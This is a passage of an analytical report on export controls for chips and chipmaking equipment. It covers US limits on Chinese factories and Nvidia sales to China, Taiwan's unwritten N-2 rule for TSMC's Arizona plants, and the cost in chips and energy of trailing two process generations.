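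Coordinating national controls in this way avoids Russia's veto, but it does not prevent undercutting, because each government still decides on its own licences and can change its rules when it likes. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that in December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to its Entity List and again extended its authority over foreign-made products. Its allies had no obligation to restrict the same companies.

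### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would force allied countries to tighten their controls on chip exports to China. Its effect would be similar to that of a "no undercut" rule, but the United States would impose it rather than negotiate it with the other suppliers.

*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in late November that the Dutch government thought the US chip curbs bill went too far and would hurt European industry. The Netherlands has more at stake than most countries because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines.

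By 9 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional negotiators had included it and two other chip-export bills in the annual defence bill, which they published on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the text would go to a House committee the next day and then for final votes in both chambers. Members of both parties support the new controls, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

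### China's objections

China's government argues that exclusive export-control groups unfairly restrict other countries' access to technology. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, which expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it.

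China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, since 2004. It objects mainly to regimes whose rules affect what it can buy but which it cannot join. Under Wassenaar's founding document, membership is open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that meet its criteria, but every existing member must approve a new one. The United States could therefore veto China's admission even if China met all the criteria.

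The complaint applies more strongly to the newer controls. Wassenaar at least has published admission criteria and a list that more than forty countries have agreed on. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinated their 2022 and 2023 controls outside any formal organization that China could apply to join.

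## The change in 2022 from a relative limit to a fixed one

In September 2022 the US government publicly dropped the aim of staying a set number of chip generations ahead. Three weeks later it set a limit for factories in China at 16/14 nm, which stays fixed as the leading edge advances. SMIC was already past that limit and has improved its processes since. US policy on finished AI chips has partly returned to the older, relative approach. In January 2026 the government opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip that was no longer the company's best.

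### Sullivan's speech

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced the change at a technology summit on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the previous approach as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

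Sullivan argued that advances in computing drive military modernization and discoveries in nearly every scientific field, so a lead in chips brings other advantages. The United States also faced a competitor determined to overtake it and willing to spend almost without limit to do so.

In the speech, Sullivan also cited the controls imposed on Russia earlier that year. He said they had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and he took this as evidence that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. Russia's experience is weak evidence for how controls would affect China, though, because Russia had to import most of its chips, while China has a large chip industry.

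In his speech, Sullivan called the idea of a relative advantage a "longstanding premise". This supports the account of the officials who had told GAO about the two-generation practice over that of the departments that denied it, although he gave no dates or details.

A licensing officer cannot tell from "as large a lead as possible" which machines to refuse. Taken literally, the phrase would justify blocking every sale that helped a Chinese chipmaker at all. On 7 October, the Commerce Department set numerical limits.

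### The October 2022 thresholds

The new rule restricted supplies to any factory in China that makes chips at or beyond one of three thresholds. They appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the legal text from the Commerce Department's export-control office:

- **Logic:** a process of 16/14 nm or finer, or any process with non-planar transistors.
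- **DRAM:** a half-pitch of 18 nm or less.
- **NAND:** 128 layers or more.

The logic threshold has two numbers because companies gave similar processes different names. Transistors built on upright fins are non-planar, and under the legal text that is enough to bring a factory under the rule, whatever the process is called. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the threshold as if a process had to meet both the fin test and the numerical one. The difference matters because a chipmaker can rename a process, but a laboratory can still check whether its transistors have fins.

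NAND is the flash memory that keeps data in phones and computers when the power is off. Manufacturers increase its capacity largely by stacking more layers of memory cells, so this threshold is a minimum number of layers rather than a feature size.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knows the item will help make chips in such a factory. If the exporter doesn't know what the factory makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. American citizens and companies also need a licence to service or help supply foreign-made machines there. The department presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, but judges each case on its merits if the factory's owner has its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of friendly countries.

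The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2022 limit by arguing that advanced chips help China model nuclear explosions, design missiles, make faster military decisions and monitor its citizens. This reasoning fits a fixed limit well, because a chip that can simulate a missile can still do so after TSMC adopts a newer process. A relative limit fits a different concern, that American forces and companies should have better chips than their rivals.

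Revisions in 2023 and 2024 left the logic threshold at 16/14 nm. The October 2023 revision combined the three tests into a single definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits". In December 2024 the department replaced the half-pitch test for DRAM with measures such as memory-cell area and the amount of data stored per square millimetre. Most other changes concerned which machines, buyers and foreign-made goods the controls covered.

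### How the two kinds of limit behave

A fixed limit widens the legal lag by one generation each time the leader advances by one, while a relative limit keeps the lag constant because the finest permitted process advances with the leader. The table compares the two limits over the sequence 16/14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm, followed by TSMC's planned 1.4 nm process.

| Date | Leading process | Steps back to 16/14 nm | Steps if 10 nm is not counted | Finest process a two-generation limit would allow |
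|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 5 nm | 3 | 2 | 10 nm, or 16/14 nm if 10 nm is not counted |
| Late 2026 | 2 nm | 5 | 4 | 5 nm |
| 2028, if A14 is on time | 1.4 nm | 6 | 5 | 3 nm |

The number of generations between 14 nm and 7 nm depends on whether 10 nm counts as a full step. If the node names are treated as lengths, it does, because going from 14 to 10 and from 10 to 7 are both cuts of about 30%. But SMIC went straight from 14 nm to its 7 nm class and gained only 1.4 doublings in logic density, rather than the two that two full steps would imply.

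If 10 nm is not counted as a generation, the new fixed limit started two generations behind the leading process, the same point a two-generation limit would have used. The fixed limit was slightly stricter because it restricted 16/14 nm itself, which a two-generation limit would have allowed. The difference has grown since then because TSMC has advanced two generations. A two-generation limit would now permit equipment for 5 nm, while the fixed limit still restricts equipment for 16/14 nm and below.

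The fixed limit looks less severe when measured by transistor density. SMIC's 14 nm process fits an estimated 34 million transistors per square millimetre. This estimate draws on SMIC's figures for N+1 and the density that Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply for N+2, and assumes that the two processes are about equally dense. TSMC's N2 fits at least 230 million, or about 2.7 doublings more. Five named steps therefore amount to roughly three generations in the older sense.

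A relative limit also weakens as the density gain from each generation shrinks. In 2001, a two-generation lead meant about 3.7 times as many transistors in the same area, compared with about 1.7 times today (N2 over N5). If the United States had kept the relative limit, it would have been protecting a much smaller advantage than before. Sullivan did not make this argument, but it is a good reason to stop defining the limit by generations, even if one thinks a modest lead is enough.

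### A limit SMIC had already passed

SMIC was already selling simple 7 nm chips when the rule took effect, and within a year it was making 7 nm processors for Huawei's phones.

Under US law, the government could restrict what suppliers provided to SMIC, but it could not order the company to stop making these chips. SMIC already had suitable foreign machines, and Japan and the Netherlands did not add their own controls until 2023. The rule also applied to particular factories, not whole companies, so a supplier could still equip an SMIC factory that made only older chips.

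In late 2026 the legal limit is five generations behind TSMC's leading process, while SMIC is three behind, so anyone who infers China's lag from the legal limit will overstate it by two generations. The limit is four generations behind if 10 nm isn't counted as a generation, and SMIC is two behind if its lag is measured from the 3 nm process that TSMC led with in 2024.

The fixed limit may still have had an effect. SMIC's next step would be 5 nm, which is now two generations behind, so officials following the old practice could approve equipment for it. Under the fixed limit, they would presume refusal. The rule's main effect today may therefore be at 5 nm, well past the threshold written into it, though this is hard to separate from the effect of the older Dutch ban on EUV sales.

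### The H20 and the return of relative reasoning

The October 2022 rule also restricted finished chips for AI and supercomputers, regardless of who made them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for China. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Nvidia built one of these, the H20, to fit within the US limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 anyway, then reversed the decision three months later.

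Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by describing the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers using American technology. His first argument returned to a relative limit, now applied to products instead of factories, under which a chip was safe to sell if the United States had a sufficiently better one.

A new generation of Nvidia chips doesn't always use a new generation of manufacturing. TSMC makes both the H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the newer Blackwell chips on versions of its 5 nm process. Both are at N-2 today, but Blackwell chips are much more powerful. A limit on finished chips therefore has to be based on their performance rather than on the process used to make them.

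### The H200 decision

President Donald Trump said in late 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. This was a much larger concession than the H20. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly seven times as many as the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, formally replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings. The first is a "total processing performance" of 21,000. This measure is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the ceiling is about 1,300 trillion operations a second, so the H200 qualifies with a score of about 15,800.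 The second ceiling limits the speed at which the chip reads its memory to 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, and the exporter had to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for American customers' chips.
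- An independent US laboratory had to check the chips' performance before export.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and military uses remained off limits.

The bureau said the change was needed to maintain US technological superiority and leadership in AI. It said the conditions would keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding US capabilities or supply. This reasoning is relative because it depends on whether the United States stays ahead.

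The policy combines fixed and relative limits and, like the factory limit, tightens over time if nobody changes it. The performance ceilings are fixed numbers, so the best chip China can buy will fall further behind Nvidia's newest unless the department raises them. The cap on shipments is relative to American purchases of the same product, so once American customers stop buying H200s, the number that China may buy stops growing too.

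Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that H200 chips bound for China passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The licensing rule is consistent with this, because it eased the policy only for exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from another country still faced a presumption of denial.

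### The critics' replies

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales for months. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." According to Technopolis News, the critics wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power to preserve the American lead in AI.

Supporters of selling the H200 to China compare it with Nvidia's newest products, and by that standard it is old. Opponents compare it with what a Chinese AI company could otherwise get, which is a limited number of 7 nm-class chips from Chinese factories. A chip can be behind Nvidia's best and still be a large improvement on those, so the number of generations between two American products is a poor measure of what the sale adds to China's capabilities.

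Some criticism is compatible with relative limits. On 16 November 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, welcomed a new restriction on remote access, saying that America's "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Taken literally, his statement does not rule out selling chips that are no longer the most advanced.

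Critics also objected to the buyers. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records covering December 2025 to May 2026. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also lists approvals for 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

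All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr notes that the department added some approved buyers only after they got their licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

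### From approvals to a halt

Few of the approved chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The Chinese government was one obstacle, because it issued its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had begun, but that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The US policy covered only users in China and Macau, so there were few places to put those chips. Hong Kong was one possibility, since US export rules treat it as part of China.

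Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

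The US government was also restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at a combined processing performance of 12 million, which about 570 chips at the January ceiling would reach. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

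Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include a repeal of the January policy, so in December 2026 US companies can still apply to sell H200-class chips to China, but Nvidia has no plans to ship more. Congress may soon restrict such sales itself. The annual defence bill that contains the MATCH Act also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which its sponsors introduced to let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China.

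## Taiwan's N-2 rule for its own chipmakers

Taiwan's N-2 rule, which is supposed to keep TSMC's factories abroad at least two generations behind its most advanced one at home, is not written into any law. On 8 December 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council (the government's science ministry), told the legislature that TSMC was following the rule but that it was not written down, according to the Taiwanese news report *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (蕃新聞, 2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai described keeping core technology in Taiwan as a tacit understanding between government and industry.

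On the usual count of generations, TSMC's plans for Arizona do not meet N-2. They fit a one-generation rule.

### What the law says

The closest thing to a legal basis is Article 22 of Taiwan's main industrial policy law, which the legislature amended on 18 April 2025. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), the official English text, a company needs approval before it invests abroad if the investment meets any of three conditions:

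- It goes to a specified country or region.
- It involves a specified industry or technology.
- It reaches a specified amount.

The ministry can refuse the investment, approve part of it or attach conditions. It can do so on the grounds of national security, harm to the economy, a conflict with Taiwan's international agreements, or a serious unresolved labour dispute at the company. It can also order changes at a foreign business already running and, in serious cases, order the company to withdraw its investment.

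The earlier version of Article 22 required approval only for investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million), according to the Taipei Times (2025). The amendment lets the ministry review an investment because of its technology as well as its size. Neither version mentions generations. The statute leaves the ministry to list the countries, technologies and amounts in regulations, and the cabinet to decide when Article 22 takes effect.

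The fines are tiny for the chip industry. The promulgated amendment caps them at NT$1 million for investing without approval and NT$10 million each time a company ignores an order to correct, stop or withdraw the investment. The larger fine is about US$306,000, while the government has estimated that a 2 nm factory in the United States would cost US$28–30 billion. The power to order a withdrawal threatens TSMC much more than the fines do.

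A separate law, the National Security Act, protects a list of "national core key technologies" whose leak abroad would seriously damage Taiwan's security, competitiveness or economy. A legal overview reposted on SemiWiki, an industry forum, lists advanced packaging and the design of AI chips among them. The act punishes people who steal trade secrets about these technologies or use them without authorization. TSMC owns its secrets, so the act does not obviously stop the company from using them in its Arizona factory. The list could still matter if the ministry uses it to decide which technologies need approval under Article 22.

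In practice, the government's main control is its review of each large transfer of money. On 2 July 2026 the economics ministry approved TSMC's investment of $20 billion in its Arizona subsidiary for a wafer factory and a packaging plant. It was the sixth such approval and brought the total to $44 billion, according to *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社).

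After TSMC pledged a further $100 billion later in July, the ministry put the company's announced US investment at $265 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *川普稱台晶片公司投資美國5千億美元 經部：以公司說明為宜*. The six approvals covered about a sixth of that total, so the government still has many chances to refuse investments or attach conditions. Investments of this size needed approval under the old law too, so these approvals are not evidence that officials applied N-2.

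### From "old-time rules" to N-2

Officials have changed their description of the rule several times in two years. After Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024, some in Taiwan worried that the United States would force TSMC to make 2 nm chips in Arizona ahead of schedule. J.W. Kuo, then economics minister, told legislators on 7 November that the company could not "currently" make them abroad because of technology protection rules, the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

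Three weeks later a legislator asked Wu about a different rule. Local media had reported that ministries had agreed to make TSMC wait three years after starting mass production of a process in Taiwan before investing in it abroad. Wu did not confirm the rule but said 2 nm production in the United States would begin "more or less" in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of the Central News Agency. Production in Taiwan was due to start in 2025.

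On 10 January 2025, Kuo dropped the restriction. "Those were old-time rules," the minister said, according to the Taipei Times (2025), adding that private companies should make their own decisions. But TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025) reported that on 12 March Premier Cho and Liu Chin-ching, who headed the government's planning agency, told the legislature that a one-generation rule, "N-1", would apply to TSMC's latest US investment. When the legislature passed the amendment to Article 22 in April, Cho linked it to the same rule, according to heise online's *Now official*.

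By the end of 2025 the stated lag was two generations. Lin Fa-cheng, the deputy science minister, described N-2 as the policy, but Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025) called it a proposal that the government was still evaluating. A year later Wu spoke of N-2 as a principle in force. Nobody had written down either version, so no formal decision marked the change.

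### Whether the older rule required one generation or two

Reports differ on the size of the lag required by the rule that Kuo dismissed. In November 2024 the Taipei Times wrote that Taiwanese law required factories abroad to be at least one generation behind. In January 2025 the newspaper, citing the economics ministry, put the lag at two generations. Among foreign reports of Kuo's remarks, Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* gives one generation, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* gives two.

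TSMC's first factory in Arizona opened only one generation behind the company's best process in mass production. It started making 4 nm chips around the end of 2024, using a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, when the company was already mass-producing 3 nm chips and its 2 nm process was still in trials. If a two-generation rule existed, Taiwan's government did not enforce it.

The evidence on mainland China also points to a one-generation limit. In 2002 Taiwan's economics ministry issued guidelines for chip investments on the mainland that require a special task force to review projects involving strategic technologies. The task force may include national security agencies, according to Lee (2025), in *Corporate Double Exposure*. By 2022 Taiwan required its chipmakers' mainland factories to stay at least one generation behind their factories in Taiwan. A legislator who questioned Cho in March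 2025 also described N-1 as the rule that had governed TSMC's investments in China, and asked whether it should apply to the United States too.

That standard has become very loose on paper. One generation behind 2 nm is 3 nm, which is far more advanced than the 16/14 nm threshold at which US controls on factories in China begin. A Taiwanese company trying to build an advanced factory on the mainland would therefore face US restrictions long before it reached the one-generation limit.

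### Which processes Arizona could run

N-2 is harder to apply when TSMC has two leading processes at once. N2P is a refined version of N2, while A16 moves the power wires to the back of the chip, leaving more room on the front for signal wires. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* predicted that TSMC would offer both from late 2026, with N2P for products that don't need the new power delivery and A16 for power-hungry computing chips. It was unclear which one the government would treat as the leading process.

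The answer matters because A16 could count as another version of 2 nm or as its own generation. The table shows the most advanced process Arizona could run in each case.

| Best process in Taiwan | N-2, A16 as a version of 2 nm | N-2, A16 as a generation | N-1, A16 as a version of 2 nm | N-1, A16 as a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 5 nm class, including 4 nm | 5 nm class, including 4 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm |
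| N2P and A16 | 5 nm class, including 4 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm |
| A14, due in 2028 | 3 nm | 2 nm | 2 nm, including A16 | A16 |

Once A16 is in production, counting it as a generation loosens N-2 by one step, so an official who wanted to approve a factory could count A16 instead of changing the rule. N-2 with A16 counted then allows the same things as N-1 without it, except that A16 itself would have to stay in Taiwan when A14 arrives.

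Wu proposed a different test in December 2026, saying that the next generation is roughly the current one multiplied by 0.7. So 1.4 nm follows 2 nm, and two generations behind 1.4 nm is about 2.9 nm (1.4 ÷ 0.7 ÷ 0.7). A 3 nm factory abroad would pass once A14 was in production. If A16 were the most advanced process, the limit would be about 3.3 nm and the same factory would narrowly fail. The results are clear only because the test treats process names as lengths, which they no longer are.

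An example attributed to Lin in late 2025 is much more permissive. According to RobotDyn's *Taiwan Ensures Chip Mastery by Holding TSMC's Top Tech Within Borders*, production at 1.2 or 1.4 nm in Taiwan would allow 1.6 nm abroad. That is a two-generation gap only if Taiwan's most advanced node is 1.2 nm and every node name counts as a generation. By Wu's test, 1.6 nm is less than half a generation behind 1.4 nm. The site is a weak source for a minister's exact words, but if it is accurate, two senior officials at the same ministry used incompatible definitions.

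### How the Arizona schedule compares

In early 2025, TSMC planned to make 3 nm and 2 nm chips at its second Arizona factory in 2028, and 2 nm or more advanced chips at a third by the end of the decade. The second factory's 3 nm production is now expected in 2027, according to reports. The comparison below uses that date and the early 2025 plan for the third factory, which could make either 2 nm or A16 chips.

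| Arizona factory | Process and start date | Best process in Taiwan at the time | Generations behind, A16 as a version of 2 nm | Generations behind, A16 as a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm, around the end of 2024 | 3 nm | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3 nm, 2027 | 2 nm and A16 | 1 | 2 |
| Third, running 2 nm | 2 nm, by 2030 | A14 | 1 | 2 |
| Third, running A16 | A16, by 2030 | A14 | 1 | 1 |

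If A16 counts as a version of 2 nm, every factory on the schedule is one generation behind when it opens. If A16 counts as a separate generation, some of the factories meet N-2, but the first factory did not when it opened, and a factory running A16 would not either.

Wu defended the second factory by comparing it with 1.4 nm, which the minister said would begin in Taiwan in the second half of 2027. But TSMC has scheduled mass production of A14, its 1.4 nm process, for 2028, according to Focus Taiwan. Wu may have meant trial production, which does not normally count. On TSMC's date, Arizona would be one generation behind from the start of its 3 nm production until some time in 2028. The factory's previous schedule, which was a year later, would have avoided most of this problem, because 3 nm in Arizona and A14 in Taiwan would have started in the same year.

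The reported three-year wait fits the schedule better than N-2 does. Under the three-year wait, TSMC could make 2 nm chips in Arizona from 2028 and A16 chips from late 2029, if A16 production in Taiwan began in late 2026 as planned. A time-based rule also avoids arguments about what counts as a generation, since each process has its own start date.

### The silicon shield

Officials give two reasons for keeping the best technology at home. The economic reason is that Taiwan's lead depends on its engineers, its research, and what the industry calls mother factories, where a company gets a new process working before copying it elsewhere. Wu told the legislature that the mother factories for all advanced processes would stay in Taiwan, and that chipmakers would find it hard to develop future technology the same way anywhere else.

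The other reason is security. Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". The theory is that allied countries have a strong reason to defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack if they depend on its chips and can't replace them from factories elsewhere. Nobody can test this directly, because it predicts what foreign governments would do in a war.

A generation rule protects only part of that dependence. N-2 currently allows 5 nm-class production abroad, which is enough for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. If factories in Arizona could make enough of them, American buyers would lose only the newest one or two generations of existing chips in a war that stopped Taiwan's factories. They would also lose the source of TSMC's next process, which might matter more over time.

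The number of wafers Arizona can make therefore matters at least as much as their generation, and N-2 does not limit that number. Taiwan's current economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has emphasized volume rather than generation. In July 2026 Kung said that TSMC had 16 factories under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that the United States could never match that number (中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). In October Kung predicted that Taiwan would still have 70–80% of advanced chip capacity in 2035, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／川普要掌握台50%晶片產能 龔明鑫回應*. If that forecast is right, the allies will still depend on Taiwan into the 2030s, even if Arizona is only one generation behind.

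### Objections in Washington, industry and Taiwan

President Trump's public statements have focused on volume, such as his claim that the United States will control half of the world's chip capacity. A U.S.-Taiwan trade agreement also provides for $250 billion of investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees from Taiwan's government. Taiwan can satisfy these demands without breaking N-2, because the rule doesn't limit how many older-generation factories TSMC can build.

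TSMC's plan for A16 conflicts more directly with the rule. In November 2024 the company signed an agreement with the US Commerce Department for up to $6.6 billion in subsidies and pledged to bring A16 to the United States. Under a strict N-2 rule, TSMC could not make A16 there until the generation after A14 was in production in Taiwan, regardless of how Taiwan's government classified A16. TSMC could therefore keep its pledge only if the United States accepted a long delay or Taiwan made an exception.

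Kuo made the commercial objection in January 2025, arguing that TSMC's factories should serve its customers and noting that 60% of the world's chip-design companies are in the United States. Lee, a lawyer, is concerned that the amended statute gives officials so much discretion that companies may become tools of national strategy while also having to satisfy other governments' investment rules. An unwritten N-2 rule adds to the uncertainty, because TSMC plans factories years in advance and cannot look up which process the government will count as the leader.

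Some legislators in Taiwan think the rule is too weak. Liu Shu-pin, an opposition member who questioned Wu on 8 December, argued that because the rule had no legal basis or penalty, companies could move their technology out if Taiwan became unstable, especially once they had research centres abroad. Liu asked the government to explain the rule's legal basis and how it defines a generation. In reply, Wu cited the consensus with industry and the government's representation on TSMC's board. Article 22 would let the economics ministry make a generation limit a condition of its next approval for Arizona, and enforce it with fines and possibly a withdrawal order.

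## What a two-generation lag costs in computing power and weapons

In the textbook case, a factory two generations behind gets about a quarter as many transistors from each wafer as the leader does. Recent generations have brought smaller gains, so it now gets closer to half as many, and its chips use roughly twice the electricity for the same work. China's shortfall in AI computing is much larger. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. The effect on weapons is harder to measure, since many need far less computing than an AI data centre.

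### A worked example

Suppose two factories make the same chip, and a finished wafer costs $10,000 at both. The leading factory fits 100 chips on a wafer and 80 of them work, so each working chip costs $125.

The follower is two generations behind, and each generation ideally shrinks a chip's length and width by 28%. Its chips therefore take up 3.7 times the area of the leader's (1 ÷ 0.72⁴), and only 27 fit on a wafer. With the leader's 80% yield, each working chip would cost about $465, or 3.7 times the leader's cost. With half that yield, 11 chips per wafer would work, and each would cost about $930, or 7.4 times the leader's cost.

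All of these inputs are assumptions, but halving the yield has some basis, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If both factories had the same number of defects per square millimetre, and 80% of the leader's chips worked, only about 44% of the follower's would (0.8 to the power of 3.7).

The assumption that wafers cost the same is harder to justify. An older process usually costs less per wafer, which would narrow the gap, but SMIC's extra printing steps raise its costs.

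### What recent generations have delivered

The leader's advantage is smaller for today's processes. TSMC says that its N3E process, a version of 3 nm, fits about 1.6 times as much logic into a given area as its 5 nm process, and that N2P, a version of 2 nm, fits 1.2 times as much as N3E. Together the two steps give a factor of 1.9, slightly more than the 1.7 that Ahmad and Wagner's densities imply.

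A whole chip shrinks less than its logic does, because memory cells and analog circuits have almost stopped shrinking. For the step from 7 nm to 5 nm, SemiWiki lists density gains of 1.84 times for logic, 1.35 for on-chip memory and 1.3 for analog circuits. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* describes a typical phone processor as 60% logic, 30% memory and 10% analog and input/output circuits. Dividing each share by its gain and adding the results gives a chip with 62% of its original area, in line with the 35–40% reduction TSMC projected. For the step from 5 nm to 3 nm, Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, gives a density gain of 1.3 times for the whole chip.

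The table multiplies these figures together. The "half yield" column keeps the assumption from the worked example.

| Leader and follower | Chips per wafer, leader ÷ follower | With half the leader's yield | Energy for the same work, follower ÷ leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ideal 28% steps | 3.7 | 7.4 | Not defined |
| 2 nm and 5 nm, logic only | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 nm and 5 nm, whole chip | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
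| 2 nm and 7 nm, whole chip | 2.3–2.5 | 4.6–5.0 | 3.3 |

The energy figures come from power savings of 30%, 32% and 36% for the three steps from 7 nm to 2 nm. They apply only if designers use each improvement entirely to reduce power. A designer who wants a faster chip has to give up some of the saving.

Most of the benefit of moving to a newer chipmaking process now comes from energy savings. A company that moves a whole chip from 5 nm to 2 nm gets only 1.5 times as many chips from a wafer, but each can do the same work with less than half the electricity.

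### The gap between individual chips

The Ascend 950 is the best AI chip that Huawei is producing in 2026. In a 2026 report, the research group Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia's B300. At 4-bit precision, the coarsest arithmetic that AI models commonly use, the B300 can perform 13,500 trillion operations a second, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2,000 trillion.

The gap depends on the type of arithmetic. Nvidia designed the B300 to be unusually fast at 4-bit work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists its 8-bit speed as 4,500 trillion operations a second. The Ascend performs 1,000 trillion, so the B300 is 4.5 times as fast. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, where the B300 is only twice as fast as the better version of the Ascend 950.

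Transistor density accounts for little of this gap. TSMC makes the B300 on a version of its 5 nm process, which is only about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3. Size is a bigger factor. The B300 has two dies (single pieces of silicon) of roughly 850 square millimetres each, about the largest a lithography machine can print, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. Density and area together give the B300 about 2.6 times as many transistors. The rest of the gap comes from differences such as circuit design, clock speed and power supply.

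SMIC's manufacturing lag probably affects die size as well. Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which TSMC had reportedly made. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because it now relies on SMIC, where large dies would fail too often. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor work. At the same defect density, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones.

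Peak speeds also don't account for differences in software. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although the two have similar specifications on paper. DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. Epoch AI notes that one software package produced nearly five times as much output as another on identical Nvidia hardware. Better software could therefore make up a good part of Huawei's disadvantage without any improvement in its chips.

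### Four years behind, and what that means

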